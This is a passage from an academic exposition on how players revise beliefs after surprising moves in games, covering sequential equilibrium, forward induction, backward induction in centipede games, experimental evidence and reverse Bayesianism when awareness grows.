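The derivation then adds three mild assumptions about how players think. First, a player that considers a history possible also considers its earlier stages possible, provided they are consistent with the new information. Second, a player has some plan for each of its own decision points that it considers possible. Third, if a player considers two of these points possible and can't tell them apart, its plan is the same at both, because it can't act on a difference it can't observe.

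The final assumption is much stronger. It requires a single ranking to account for every player's beliefs, so that any two players would respond to the same news in the same way. Bonanno proves that, under this assumption, the shared ranking is a plausibility order. The AGM postulates imply that each player has a ranking, but not that the rankings match, and buyers with different experience may well interpret a refusal differently. The seller in the opening example accepts 60 because it knows how this buyer would interpret a refusal, so the equilibrium depends on the shared ranking, which is the assumption the derivation supports least.

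### How much the order leaves open

A strategy profile determines which actions reduce plausibility, so it rules out explanations of a surprise that add a further deviation to one that would have been enough. The AGM postulates alone do not rule these out, because they allow a buyer to respond to a refusal by rejecting both p and q.

The order usually doesn't determine how different deviations compare. After a refusal, either the supplier charged 70 and the seller sensibly refused, or the supplier charged 50 and the seller refused anyway. Each history contains one unexpected action, and the conditions allow either history to be more plausible. They also allow a tie, in which case r can be any number strictly between 0 and 1. Kreps and Wilson's definition leaves the same freedom, since it doesn't fix how likely one mistake is relative to the other. To compare the two histories, the buyer still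 has to make the original choice between p and q.

Sequential rationality does narrow the range. If the seller is to accept 60, r can be at most 1/2, because otherwise the buyer would raise its offer and the seller would do better to refuse. But this is an odd reason to hold a belief. The belief is acceptable because it supports the behaviour that everyone was assumed to expect, not because of any record of how often suppliers raise prices or sellers hold out. If the buyer's records show that suppliers raise their prices far more often than sellers hold out, the buyer should conclude that the seller will probably not accept 60.

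### Declining to choose a belief

Milchtaich objects to this way of justifying beliefs. Equilibrium strategies sustain themselves because a player gains nothing by departing from them. Beliefs at unreached points have no such support, and they can't be conventions either, since nobody ever uses them.

A small game illustrates the objection. Player 1 can leave with a payoff of 1 or enter by one of two doors, L or R. If player 1 enters, player 2 chooses l or r without seeing which door player 1 used. Player 1 then gets 2 if player 2 chooses l and nothing if player 2 chooses r. Player 2 gets 1 for matching the door and nothing otherwise. In one sequential equilibrium, player 1 leaves because player 2 would respond to entry by assuming door R and choosing r. If player 2 assumed door L instead, it would choose l, and player 1 would do better to enter. Nothing in the equilibrium justifies assuming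 one door rather than the other.

Milchtaich's alternative, agnostic sequential equilibrium, requires a strategy to be optimal under every reasonable belief. The reasonable beliefs at an unreached information set come from the minimal sets of actions that would make it reachable if the players took them and otherwise followed σ. A set is minimal if removing any action would leave the information set unreachable. Each minimal set yields one belief by Bayes' rule. In the door game there are two such beliefs, certainty of L and certainty of R. Neither l nor r is best under both, so the equilibrium in which player 1 always leaves does not meet the requirement. If player 1 enters by L and player 2 chooses l, the strategies do meet it, because every information set is reached and Bayes' rule determines every belief.

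Minimal explanations also avoid the problem that Kreps and Ramey found, because they never require a player to expect further deviations. A strategy profile is an agnostic sequential equilibrium exactly when it forms a sequential equilibrium with every system of beliefs that is consistent with it in Kreps and Wilson's sense.

This standard is demanding. A price of 70 and a seller holding out are both minimal explanations of the refusal. The buyer's best reply is 80 under the first explanation and 60 under the second, so the sale at 60 doesn't meet the standard. Some games have no agnostic sequential equilibrium. If player 1 could get 3 by leaving in the door game, leaving would be player 1's best choice, but player 2's plan would still have to be best under both beliefs, and no plan is. For such games, Milchtaich proposes a set-valued solution that predicts that player 1 will leave and doesn't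 specify what player 2 would do.

That is reasonable for an economist who wants to predict the outcome, but it doesn't help a buyer that has been refused and must make an offer. The buyer needs grounds for excluding some explanations. Forward induction can provide some by considering what a deviating player might have hoped to gain. Excluding beliefs makes Milchtaich's test easier to pass, because a strategy has to be optimal under fewer of them, but it makes sequential equilibrium harder to satisfy, because fewer beliefs are left that could justify the strategy.

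### Computing the equilibria

*Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) presents an algorithm for finding Bonanno's equilibria in two-player games. It adapts counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), in which a program plays a game against itself repeatedly and shifts probability towards actions with high regret, meaning those that would have done better than its past play. CFR finds Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games. It weights the regret at each information set by the probability that the other players' moves lead there, so poor play at points they are unlikely to reach adds little regret and may go uncorrected.

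The new algorithm, PBE-CFR, drops this weighting and calculates regret as though play had already reached the information set, using the player's current beliefs about which point in the set play has reached. After each round, it builds a plausibility order from the current strategies and updates the beliefs. At information sets that play can reach, it applies Bayes' rule. At the others, it divides the probability equally among the most plausible points.

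Konicki and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games the result converges to a sequentially rational one. After T rounds, the most a player could gain by changing its action at one information set is at most the range of its payoffs times the number of actions there, divided by √T. The proof doesn't cover other games, so they tested the algorithm on about 2,000 games derived from variants of the card game Goofspiel, with payoffs of around 10. They recorded the largest such gain in each game and averaged the results:

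| Rounds | Smaller variant | Larger variant |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0104 | 0.0113 |
| 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |
| 2,000 | 0.0078 | 0.0097 |
| 5,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0096 |

The strategies were already close to sequentially rational after 500 rounds, and more rounds helped only a little. PBE-CFR was usually slower than CFR, but their running times were of the same order of magnitude.

A further experiment tested whether the refinement helps when a game is too large to write out. For such games, researchers can build a small model from simulations, solve it, use reinforcement learning to find good responses to the solution, add those responses to the model and repeat. In a Goofspiel variant, solving the model with PBE-CFR mostly led to better models than solving it with CFR. In a bargaining game, where two players with private valuations made alternating offers, neither method was clearly better.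 Konicki and colleagues suggest that beliefs could make little difference there because the bargaining models contained few information sets with more than one point.

Bonanno's definition does not require equal division and can conflict with it. Suppose player 1 makes an unexpected move, and then a chance event that player 2 can't observe has two outcomes, with odds of 9 to 1. Both outcomes count as equally plausible, so equal division gives each a probability of 1/2, but Bonanno's condition requires 0.9 and 0.1. Konicki and colleagues state a looser definition, which requires Bayes' rule only at information sets that play reaches.

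Equal division also depends on how someone draws the game tree. For the buyer, it gives r = 1/2, the value at which repeating 60 and offering 80 are equally good. If the tree listed a price of 70 due to a shortage and one due to a tax as separate possibilities, r would rise to 2/3 and the buyer would offer 80.

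## Which belief about another player to give up after a surprising move

A plausibility order on histories usually doesn't determine which of two unexpected moves is more plausible, so a player who sees one still has to judge why it happened. The other player may have moved by mistake, may have aims or expectations that nobody suspected, or may not choose rationally at all. Each explanation keeps some beliefs about that player and gives up others.

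### A coordination game with an outside option

Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2001), in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, discuss a game in which these explanations lead to different replies. Player 1 can stay out, which pays both players 2, or go in. If player 1 goes in, both players choose an action without seeing the other's choice. Their payoffs, with player 1's first, are:

| | Player 2 chooses L | Player 2 chooses R |
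|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses T | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Suppose player 2 starts with two beliefs:

- Player 1 is rational, meaning that player 1 does whatever has the highest expected payoff given player 1's own beliefs.
- Player 1 expects player 2 to choose R.

A rational player who expects R can get at most 1 by going in, so the two beliefs together imply that player 1 will stay out. When player 1 goes in, player 2 has to choose which belief to give up, as the buyer did with p and q.

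Let x be the probability that player 1 will now choose T. Player 2 earns x on average from L and 3(1 − x) from R, so L is better only if x is above 3/4.

### Reading the move as a slip

A player can explain a surprising move as a small mistake, as in sequential equilibrium. The player then gives up only the belief that the move was intended, and keeps every belief about what the other player wants, expects and will do next. If player 2 expected player 1 to choose B after going in, player 2 still expects B and chooses R. Player 1 is then right to stay out, and these plans form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

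This rule prevents player 2 from learning anything about player 1's plans, however deliberate the move looks. Suppose a player who means to stay out goes in by mistake with probability 0.01 and would then choose B. Player 2 also thinks player 1 might expect L and go in on purpose to choose T. If the prior probability of that is 0.02, x is about 0.67 after player 1 goes in, and R is still the better reply. If it is 0.03, x is about 0.76, and L is better. So a deliberate entry has to be about three times as likely as a slip before player 2 should switch to L. Always assuming a slip amounts to assuming that deliberate entries are far rarer than slips, and the rules of the game provide no evidence for that.

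### Keeping the belief that the player is rational

Forward induction instead assumes that the player hoped to gain by the move. Battigalli and Siniscalchi make this precise with strong belief. A player strongly believes a proposition if they are certain of it at the start of the game and stay certain at every later point compatible with it. Someone who strongly believes an opponent is rational therefore gives up that belief only after moves no rational player could have made.

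In the coordination game, going in and choosing B earns player 1 at most 1, which is less than the 2 it would get by staying out. A rational player who goes in must therefore be aiming for 3 and will choose T. Player 2 gives up the belief that player 1 expected R, and chooses L. If player 1 foresees this, it goes in and gets 3.

Player 2 could not have strongly believed both of the original propositions separately. Going in is compatible with each of them, so player 2 would have had to keep both after seeing the move, but together they imply that player 1 stays out. Player 2 can, however, strongly believe their conjunction. Going in refutes the conjunction, which leaves player 2 free to conclude that player 1 is irrational and to choose R. Player 2's conclusion therefore depends on which proposition it adopts as a working hypothesis, and the definition of strong belief doesn't give rationality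 priority over any other candidate. If player 2 strongly believed instead that player 1 expected R, it would have to conclude that player 1 was irrational. Battigalli and Siniscalchi decline to recommend any version of forward induction as the right one.

A more serious objection is that the argument works only if player 2 can imagine a rational player going in. Suppose everyone in a community has learned to expect R, and player 2 considers no other expectation possible. Going in then refutes player 1's rationality, so player 2's strong belief in that rationality no longer restricts what player 2 may think. Battigalli and Siniscalchi avoid this by using models that include every possible pattern of beliefs about beliefs. This is a sensible way to study the argument without hidden restrictions, but a real player may have good reason to think that an irrational opponent is more likely than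 one who has not learned to expect R.

This rule helps the buyer less. A seller with a cost of 70 is rational to refuse 60, but so is a seller with a cost of 50 that hopes for an offer of 80. The buyer could infer the cost from the seller's rationality if waiting reduced profit enough. Suppose the delay before a second offer cuts any profit to a quarter of its value. A seller with a cost of 50 would then earn at most 7.50 by holding out, compared with 10 by accepting, so a rational seller that refuses must have a cost of 70.

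In-Koo Cho and David Kreps used similar reasoning in the intuitive criterion, a test for equilibria in which one player has private information and sends a signal. Suppose half of all parts are sound and worth 100, the rest are faulty and worth 20, and competing buyers pay 60 because they can't tell which is which. A certificate costs 5 for a sound part and 50 for a faulty one. In one equilibrium, no seller gets a certificate because buyers would pay no more for a certified part. If a seller did get one, buyers should conclude that the part is sound and pay 100, because the seller of a faulty part would keep at most 50 after paying for the certificate, less than the 60 available without it. Sellers of sound parts would then get certificates, so the original equilibrium fails the test. Cho and Kreps acknowledged that the criterion treats a deviation as "a conscious attempt to break that equilibrium",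 and so relies heavily on everyone knowing what the equilibrium was.

### Other aims, irrationality, or no explanation

Player 2 may instead decide that it was wrong about what player 1 wants. *Minimal Belief Revision leads to Backward Induction* (Perea, 2004) proposes such a rule for games where players take turns and see every earlier move. Players start with a definite belief about each opponent's preferences, and they always believe that each opponent is carrying out an optimal strategy. If a move doesn't fit both beliefs, they change the one about preferences as little as possible.

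Perea's model doesn't cover the coordination game because the game includes a simultaneous choice, but the idea still applies. If player 2 believes player 1 is rational and is sure that player 1 expects R, player 2 must conclude that player 1 values the outcome of B and R at more than 2, perhaps out of generosity. Player 2 should then expect B and choose R. Forward induction also keeps the belief in player 1's rationality but leads to the opposite reply.

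Almost any move is optimal for some possible player, so an agent that never gives up its belief in optimal play can predict little from that belief alone. Its predictions come from the rule that it must change its other beliefs as little as possible, which again requires a measure of distance between sets of beliefs.

If player 2 keeps its beliefs about player 1's payoffs and expectations and still thinks the move was deliberate, it must stop believing that player 1 is rational. It then has no theory of what player 1 will do next. R is the better reply if T and B are equally likely, but the rule does not imply that they are. Giving up the belief in player 1's rationality may also go too far, since a person who misread one payoff may choose sensibly for the rest of the game.

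Perea's later theory, common belief in future rationality (2014), does not require players to explain past moves. At every point, each player believes that the others will choose rationally from then on, believes that the others believe this too, and so on. After player 1 goes in, T is rational for someone who expects L and B is rational for someone who expects R, so player 2 may expect either. The drawback is that player 2 ignores a good clue, which is that anyone who planned to choose B could have had 2 by staying out. The theory lets player 2 ignore it because it concerns a past choice.

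| How player 2 treats the move | What player 2 keeps | What player 2 gives up | Expected next | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a slip | Player 1 is rational and expects R | Player 1 meant to go in | B | R |
| As the move of a rational player | Player 1 is rational, with the stated payoffs | Player 1 expects R | T | L |
| As a sign of other aims | Player 1 is rational and expects R | Player 1 has the stated payoffs | B | R |
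| As irrational | Player 1 expects R and has the stated payoffs | Player 1 is rational | T or B | L or R |
| Without explaining it | Player 1 will be rational from now on | Any firm view of why player 1 went in | T or B | L or R |

### Does common belief in rationality imply backward induction?

Backward induction solves a game by starting with the last move and working back to the first. It is the usual method for finding subgame-perfect equilibria when players see every earlier move. In a centipede game, two players take turns either to take, which ends the game, or to pass. Battigalli and Siniscalchi give a version with four moves:

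| How the game ends | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes at move 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Player 2 takes at move 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Player 1 takes at move 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Player 2 takes at move 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Nobody takes | 5 | 3 |

At move 4, player 2 would take and get 4 instead of 3. Player 1 would therefore take at move 3 and get 3 instead of 2. For the same reason, player 2 would take at move 2 and get 2 instead of 1, so player 1 takes at move 1 and gets 1. Both players would have done better by passing until move 3.

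The backward induction argument is doubtful at move 2. Player 2 gets to move only if player 1 has just passed, which a player who reasons by backward induction would not do. Let w be the probability that player 2, after seeing this pass, assigns to player 1 passing again at move 3. If player 2 passes at move 2 and plans to take at move 4, player 2 earns 1 + 3w on average, so player 2 should pass if w is above 1/3. A player 1 who expects this should pass at move 1, then take 3 at move 3. This can happen even if both players start the game believing that both are rational, that both believe this, and so on, because those initial beliefs don't determine what player 2 would think after a surprise.

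Yet Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality does imply backward induction. In his model, player 2's plan for move 2 has to be best given what player 2 actually knows, including that player 1 would take at move 3. Robert Stalnaker objected that the plan should be best given what player 2 would believe if player 1 passed. In *Belief revision in games* (1998), Stalnaker says that whether a choice is rational depends on the player's policy for revising beliefs as well as on the beliefs themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) likewise attributes the apparently contradictory answers to different views of how players should respond to unexpected moves. Aumann's theorem and Stalnaker's objection are therefore compatible, but a player who has to move after a surprise still needs to decide what to believe about the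 other player.

Common belief in rationality cannot survive the pass, so requiring it to survive would not help. If it did survive, player 1 would expect player 2 to take at move 4 and would plan to take at move 3. Player 2 would know this and take at move 2. Player 1 would have foreseen that, so a rational player 1 would not have passed. After the pass, player 2 has to give up either the belief that player 1 is rational or some belief about what player 1 thinks.

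Common belief in future rationality avoids the contradiction because player 2 doesn't have to assume that the pass was rational. Player 2 still expects player 1 to take at move 3, so each step of the backward induction is valid. Perea's rule of minimal changes to preferences also leads to backward induction. In a longer game, though, a player who believes in the other's future rationality would expect the other to take at the next opportunity, even after forty passes in a row.

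### Assuming as much sophistication as the moves allow

Battigalli's best-rationalisation principle gives up beliefs about an opponent's reasoning one level at a time. Battigalli and Siniscalchi define the levels using strong belief:

- Level 0: the player is rational.
- Level 1: the player is also rational and strongly believes that the others are at level 0.
- Level 2: the player meets the conditions for level 1 and strongly believes that the others are at level 1.

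Higher levels continue the pattern. After each move, a player assumes that the others are at the highest level consistent with their moves so far. Everyone at a higher level is also at all the lower ones, so the levels are nested like Grove's spheres, with the most sophisticated players at the centre. After a surprising move, the observer moves out to the smallest sphere that contains a player who could have made it.

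In the centipede game above, players at a high enough level take at move 1. If player 1 passes, player 2 can no longer assume that player 1 is at that level, but can still assume that player 1 is rational and believes that player 2 is rational. Player 1 would then expect player 2 to take at move 4, and so would take at move 3. Player 2 therefore takes at move 2. Player 1 foresees this and takes at move 1.

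This agrees with backward induction, but the two can disagree when the payoffs change. In a game that Battigalli and Siniscalchi borrow from Philip Reny, taking at moves 1 to 4 pays (3, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (0, 3), and if nobody takes, the payoffs are (4, 0). Under backward induction, each player would take at every opportunity. If player 1 passes at move 1 planning to take at move 3, they can get at most 2, which is less than the 3 they could have taken immediately. Passing is therefore rational only if player 1 hopes to get 4, which requires player 2 to pass at both moves, even though passing at move 4 would be irrational for player 2.

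Player 2 must now choose between believing that player 1 is rational and believing that player 1 thinks player 2 is rational. Under best rationalisation, player 2 keeps the belief that player 1 is rational, expects player 1 to pass again, and passes at move 2 to take 3 at move 4. Under common belief in future rationality, player 2 expects player 1 to take at move 3, so player 2 takes at move 2.

Player 1 takes 3 at move 1 under either rule, so an observer who saw only that move couldn't tell which rule player 2 would have followed. Battigalli and Siniscalchi show more generally that if players see every earlier move and nobody is indifferent between different endings, best rationalisation with enough levels leads to the same outcome as backward induction, though the beliefs behind that outcome may differ.

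Best rationalisation is hardest to defend just after a player has made a foolish move. Player 1 may have passed because they misunderstood the payoffs, but player 2 still assumes that player 1 is reasoning as carefully as the moves allow. Battigalli and Siniscalchi acknowledge that the principle involves rather strong assumptions about how players revise their beliefs.

### When one player's move is evidence about another

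In a game with more than two players, an agent surprised by one player must also decide whether to change its beliefs about the others. Under an independence rule, the agent keeps all its beliefs about Bob when Ann does something unexpected. This rule may seem to follow from the structure of the game, because Ann's choice can't affect Bob's if neither sees what the other does.

Stalnaker's *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996) rejects the inference from causal independence to evidential independence. Two choices are causally independent if changing one would not have changed the other. They are evidentially independent if learning about one gives an observer no reason to change its beliefs about the other. The structure of a game can guarantee causal independence, but evidential independence depends on what an observer may reasonably believe. For example, two buying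 agents that run the same software on separate computers are causally independent, yet a strange bid from one is excellent evidence about the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a game in which this distinction affects what a rational player can do. Ann chooses u or d, Bob chooses l or r, and Charles chooses among three actions that pay him as follows:

- x pays 3 if Ann chooses u, and nothing otherwise.
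- y pays 2 if the others choose u and l, or d and r, and nothing otherwise.
- z pays 3 if Ann chooses d, and nothing otherwise.

If Charles gives probability 1/2 to u and l together and 1/2 to d and r together, x and z each earn 1.5 on average, and y earns 2. But y is never his best choice if he treats Ann's and Bob's choices as evidentially independent. Let α be the probability of u and β the probability of l. Then y earns

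2αβ + 2(1 − α)(1 − β),

which is at most twice the larger of α and 1 − α. The better of x and z earns three times that number. An outsider who insisted on independence would have to call Charles irrational for choosing y, even if Charles knew that Ann and Bob had learned the game from the same teacher.

A player's own choice may also be evidence about someone else's. In a prisoner's dilemma, Ann and Bob each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives Ann more whatever Bob does. But if she is sure that Bob will make the same choice as she does, she expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. The usual argument that rational players never choose a dominated action, meaning one that is worse than a particular alternative whatever the others do, depends on players not holding beliefs like this.

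The slip explanation requires two moves by the same person to be independent, which is even harder to justify. The player who went in will now choose T or B, and whatever led to the first choice may well influence the second.

### What people do in the laboratory

Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross tested forward induction in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games* (1993). Their subjects played a coordination game that paid 600 points to one player and 200 to the other if they matched, and nothing if they didn't. In the main version, player 1 could instead take an outside option that paid 300. Someone who turns down 300 should be aiming for 600, so player 2 should go along with the match that player 1 prefers. The experimenters compared this version with three others, using 165 plays of each. The percentages below exclude plays in which player 1 took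 the outside option.

| Version | Took the option | Player 1's preferred match | Player 2's preferred match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No option, simultaneous choices | – | 19% | 22% | 59% |
| Option worth 300 | 33 plays | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Option worth 100 | 3 plays | 63% | 3% | 34% |
| No option, player 1 chooses first but player 2 doesn't see the choice | – | 62% | 4% | 34% |

The last two rows weaken the support that the 90 per cent gives to forward induction. Player 2 can infer nothing about player 1's aim from a refusal of 100, because both matches pay player 1 more than that. Even so, player 1's preferred match was more than three times as common as in the version without an option. The same happened when player 1 chose first, although player 2 had no move to interpret. Players may have treated whoever acted first as entitled to the better outcome. Forward induction could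 account for the further rise from 63 to 90 per cent. But player 1 took the 300 in a fifth of the plays, and would not have done so if confident that player 2 would reason by forward induction.

Backward induction predicts that the first player in a centipede game will take the larger share of the pot at once. In Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992), the first player did so in only 37 of 662 games, and in 23 games nobody took at all. Passing was the normal opening move, so a player who treated it as a slip or as proof of irrationality would have misjudged most opponents.

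An agent can learn from experiments like these how often people slip, act generously or expect others to pass, and it needs those frequencies to predict a person's next move. The experiments are much weaker evidence about which revisions are rational. A subject who chooses R may think that player 1 slipped or that player 1 is generous, and the choice doesn't show which. A common interpretation also wouldn't be right for every opponent. If most people pass out of generosity, an agent has reason to expect another pass from a person, but not from a program that it knows was written only to maximise its own winnings.

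## Possibilities the agent had never conceived of

A player trying to explain a surprising move can consider only explanations that have occurred to it. The buyer has the same limit, because its four worlds, A to D, are the combinations of p (the seller accepts any offer above its cost) and q (the cost is 50). Suppose the buyer has never heard of leasing, and the seller answers its offer of 60 by proposing to lease the part.

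A plausibility order ranks worlds, and a world is a complete description in the agent's own language. None of the buyer's four descriptions mentions leasing. The buyer has no sentence for "the seller wants to lease", so Grove's procedure has no set of worlds to choose from. Once the buyer learns the concept, it can describe new worlds, but its old order doesn't compare them with A, B, C or D. The AGM postulates don't supply that comparison either, because they relate an agent's responses to different sentences of one fixed language.

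A null event contradicts something the agent believed. A buyer that gives a refusal probability zero gives probability 1 to "the seller won't refuse", and a refusal contradicts that belief. Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, points out that an unforeseen event has an unforeseen complement. If the buyer had never conceived of leasing, it had not assigned any credence to "the seller doesn't want to lease", so a proposal to lease contradicts no belief it had about leasing.

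Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* distinguishes two ways awareness can grow. In refinement, the agent splits possibilities it already had. For example, someone wonders whether tonight's film is in French or German and whether it is a thriller or a comedy, then realises that the language may be easy or hard, so each of the four possibilities becomes two. In expansion, the agent adds a possibility missing from its list, as when the same person realises that the film could be a drama. For the buyer, leasing could be either. It is a refinement if it serves as a reason for turning down a profitable sale, because it then splits the worlds in which p is false. It is an expansion if the buyer had assumed that sellers can only accept or refuse, because a proposal to lease is a third kind of answer.

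### Leaving room for something else

One precaution is to reserve some credence for a catch-all hypothesis, "something I haven't thought of". When leasing comes up, the buyer can move credence to it from the catch-all without changing its credences in the other hypotheses. Without a catch-all, the credences in the known hypotheses sum to 1, so the agent is certain that one of them is true, and ordinary conditioning never lowers a credence of 1.

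Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the catch-all makes sense from the agent's point of view. The catch-all is supposed to contain everything outside the agent's list, so the agent would need some grasp of a complete set of possibilities, including those it can't describe. They admit that this objection may go too far, since people have credences in many propositions they can't spell out. They also question whether such an abstract hypothesis is useful. The buyer can't work out how likely a refusal would be if "something else" were true, or what an offer of 80 would then earn.

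A catch-all can still make an agent cautious, which is useful before an irreversible decision. But if the buyer has reserved a probability of 0.1 for the unknown and then hears of leasing, it has to decide how much of that 0.1 to give to leasing, and whether 0.1 was enough.

### Reverse Bayesianism

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 for the credences an agent already had. Suppose the seller simply refuses, and the buyer considers two explanations. It has a credence of 0.6 that the cost is 70, and 0.4 that the cost is 50 and the seller is holding out. While deciding what to do, it reads about leasing, and it gives a credence of 0.25 to a third explanation, that the seller would rather lease the part than sell it. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, the buyer divides the remaining 0.75 in the old proportions:

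0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30.

The ratio is 3 to 2 before and after. If A and B are incompatible hypotheses that the agent already had, P is its old credence and P⁺ its new one, the rule is

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

Karni and Vierø call this reverse Bayesianism because their rule adds possibilities, whereas conditioning removes them. If the buyer later rules out leasing, Bayes' rule restores its earlier probabilities of 0.45/0.75 = 0.6 and 0.30/0.75 = 0.4.

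The rule must restrict A and B. If B could be "not A", preserving the ratio would fix the credence in A at its old value. The buyer would have to keep 0.6 for a cost of 70 and 0.4 for everything else, so any credence given to leasing would have to come from holding out. Steele and Stefánsson therefore state the rule for basic propositions, which contain no "not", "and" or "or".

An example from *Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2022) shows the rule's appeal. Someone believes an urn holds 50 black and 50 white marbles, then sees red marbles added. The black and white marbles are all still there, so drawing black should remain as likely as drawing white, however many red marbles were added.

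But the rule doesn't determine the buyer's credence of 0.25 in leasing. A credence of 0.01 would also satisfy it, leaving 0.594 and 0.396 for the old explanations, as would a credence of 0.9, leaving 0.06 and 0.04. The difference can affect what the buyer should do. As in the earlier game, an offer of 80 earns the buyer 20 under either of the old explanations, and a second offer of 60 earns 40 if the seller is holding out and nothing otherwise. Suppose that both offers earn nothing from a seller that wants to lease, and that asking for a lease earns 50 from such a seller and nothing from any other. If x is the credence in leasing, the buyer's expected earnings are as follows.

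| The buyer's move | Expected earnings | If x = 0.25 | If x = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer 60 again | 16(1 − x) | 12 | 11.2 |
| Offer 80 | 20(1 − x) | 15 | 14 |
| Ask for a lease | 50x | 12.5 | 15 |

The fixed ratio makes 80 a better offer than 60 whatever x is. It doesn't determine whether the buyer should ask for a lease, which is better when x exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29.

The rule also doesn't determine how much credence to reserve for further surprises. Becker and colleagues explain that a discovery may leave one fewer to make, or it may be a sign that many more remain. A later model by Karni and Vierø allows credence in further surprises to either fall or rise after a discovery.

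### When the old ratios should change

Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism fails whenever the new possibility bears on the comparison between two old ones. In one of their examples, your partner says she has to work late, and you then see her enter your best friend's house. You become convinced that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party for you, which you had not thought of. An affair now seems less likely relative to warm friendship than it did before, and this change is not irrational.

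Refinement can have the same effect. The person choosing a film realises that its language may be easy or hard. They think the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so an easy film is more likely. They also associate easy language with thrillers. Suppose their credences in a thriller and a comedy were each 0.5. If they now think the film is easy with probability 0.8, and that thrillers make up 70 per cent of easy films and 30 per cent of hard ones, their credence in a thriller rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

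Someone could object that this person should have expected a thriller all along and is only correcting careless reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the person had most of the premises but lacked the concept of language difficulty, which connects them. This seems right, because an agent that gains a concept usually gains inferences with it, and these would be of little value if they could never change its beliefs.

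Anna Mahtani found a counterexample that needs no such inference. *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?* (Pettigrew, 2022) gives a version in which you are staying with your friend Bob, who rents his flat, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give credence 1/2 to the singer being Bob and 1/2 to its being the landlord. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so your credence that the singer is a tenant is also 1/2. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. Reverse Bayesianism requires your credence in "landlord" to stay equal to your credence in "Bob" and to your credence in "tenant". "Bob" and "tenant" must then have the same credence, which leaves zero credence that the singer is the other tenant.

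The buyer can run into this problem with the numbers it already has. Suppose only sellers with a cost of 50 ever lease. The buyer's credence is then 0.45 in a cost of 70 and 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55 in a cost of 50. The ratio between the two explanations is still 3:2, but the ratio between the two costs has changed from 3:2 to 9:11. Keeping the ratio between the costs would have changed the ratio between the explanations.

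A natural repair is to apply the rule only to the agent's most specific hypotheses, which is closer to Karni and Vierø's own formulation. The rule then no longer applies to "Tenant", because "Bob" is more specific. Pettigrew has a counterexample to this version too. You know nothing about your friend Jan's politics and give credence 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative. You then learn that liberals divide into classical liberals and ordoliberals, who want the state to keep markets competitive. With four positions and still no information about how common they are, you might give each 1/4. Your credence that Jan is a liberal is now 1/2, twice your credence that Jan is a conservative, though the two were equal before.

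This example is less convincing than Mahtani's. It relies on equal division, which has the same drawback here as in game trees, because finding two names for liberals doesn't make liberals more common. Pettigrew needs only the weaker claim that equal credences are permissible for someone with no information, but a critic of equal division may reject that too. The film and the surprise party are harder cases for the repaired rule.

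Steele and Stefánsson also consider a fallback, Awareness Rigidity. It requires the agent's new credences, conditional on the truth being among the possibilities it used to consider, to equal its old credences. The buyer meets this condition. If it sets leasing aside, its credence in a cost of 70 is 0.45/0.75 = 0.6, as before, even though the overall ratio between the costs has changed. The flat example can meet it too, for instance with credences of 0.4 for the landlord, 0.4 for Bob and 0.2 for the other tenant. But in a pure refinement the old possibilities still cover everything, so the condition forbids any change in old credences. The film example therefore violates it. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether a rational agent can violate it in an expansion. They conclude that when awareness grows there is no clear boundary between the credences that the change affects and those it doesn't,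 so "change only what you must" has no definite meaning.

### What the arguments for Bayes' rule support

The arguments for ordinary conditioning might settle the matter if examples can't. Pettigrew applies six of them to cases where an agent becomes aware of new possibilities. All six support the same rule when an agent gains evidence, but in these cases they support three different rules, none of which is reverse Bayesianism.

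Anything Goes puts no constraint on the new credences. Arguments that rate a plan for changing credences by the benefit the agent expects from it support no stronger rule here, because the agent can't calculate that benefit. To calculate it for a plan that responds to evidence, the agent needs to know what it would learn in each world. The buyer's worlds specify costs and bargaining habits but not which ideas will occur to the buyer, so the buyer can't average the benefit of a plan for responding to new ideas across those worlds.

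The Weak Reflection Principle, much like the condition on averages that Jeffrey accepted, requires the agent's old credences to be a weighted average of those it might move to. An agent that breaks it is open to a Dutch book. The principle is easy to satisfy. Suppose you think Jan is equally likely to be on the left or the right. You may plan to raise your credence that he is on the left to 0.9 if you hear that the left divides into socialists and communists, as long as you also plan to lower it to 0.1 if you hear of a similar division on the right. Neither change is justified, but the two new credences average to 0.5, so the plan satisfies the principle. An observer who sees only the change you made can always imagine another that would have balanced it.

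Conservatism requires the agent to keep its exact credence in every proposition it already had an opinion about. The arguments for it assess new credences by their expected accuracy, calculated from the old credences. On the usual measures of accuracy, an agent with coherent credences expects them to be more accurate than any alternative, so if it has learned no new facts, it has no reason to change them. The buyer would have to keep the credences of 0.6 and 0.4, which leaves no credence for leasing.

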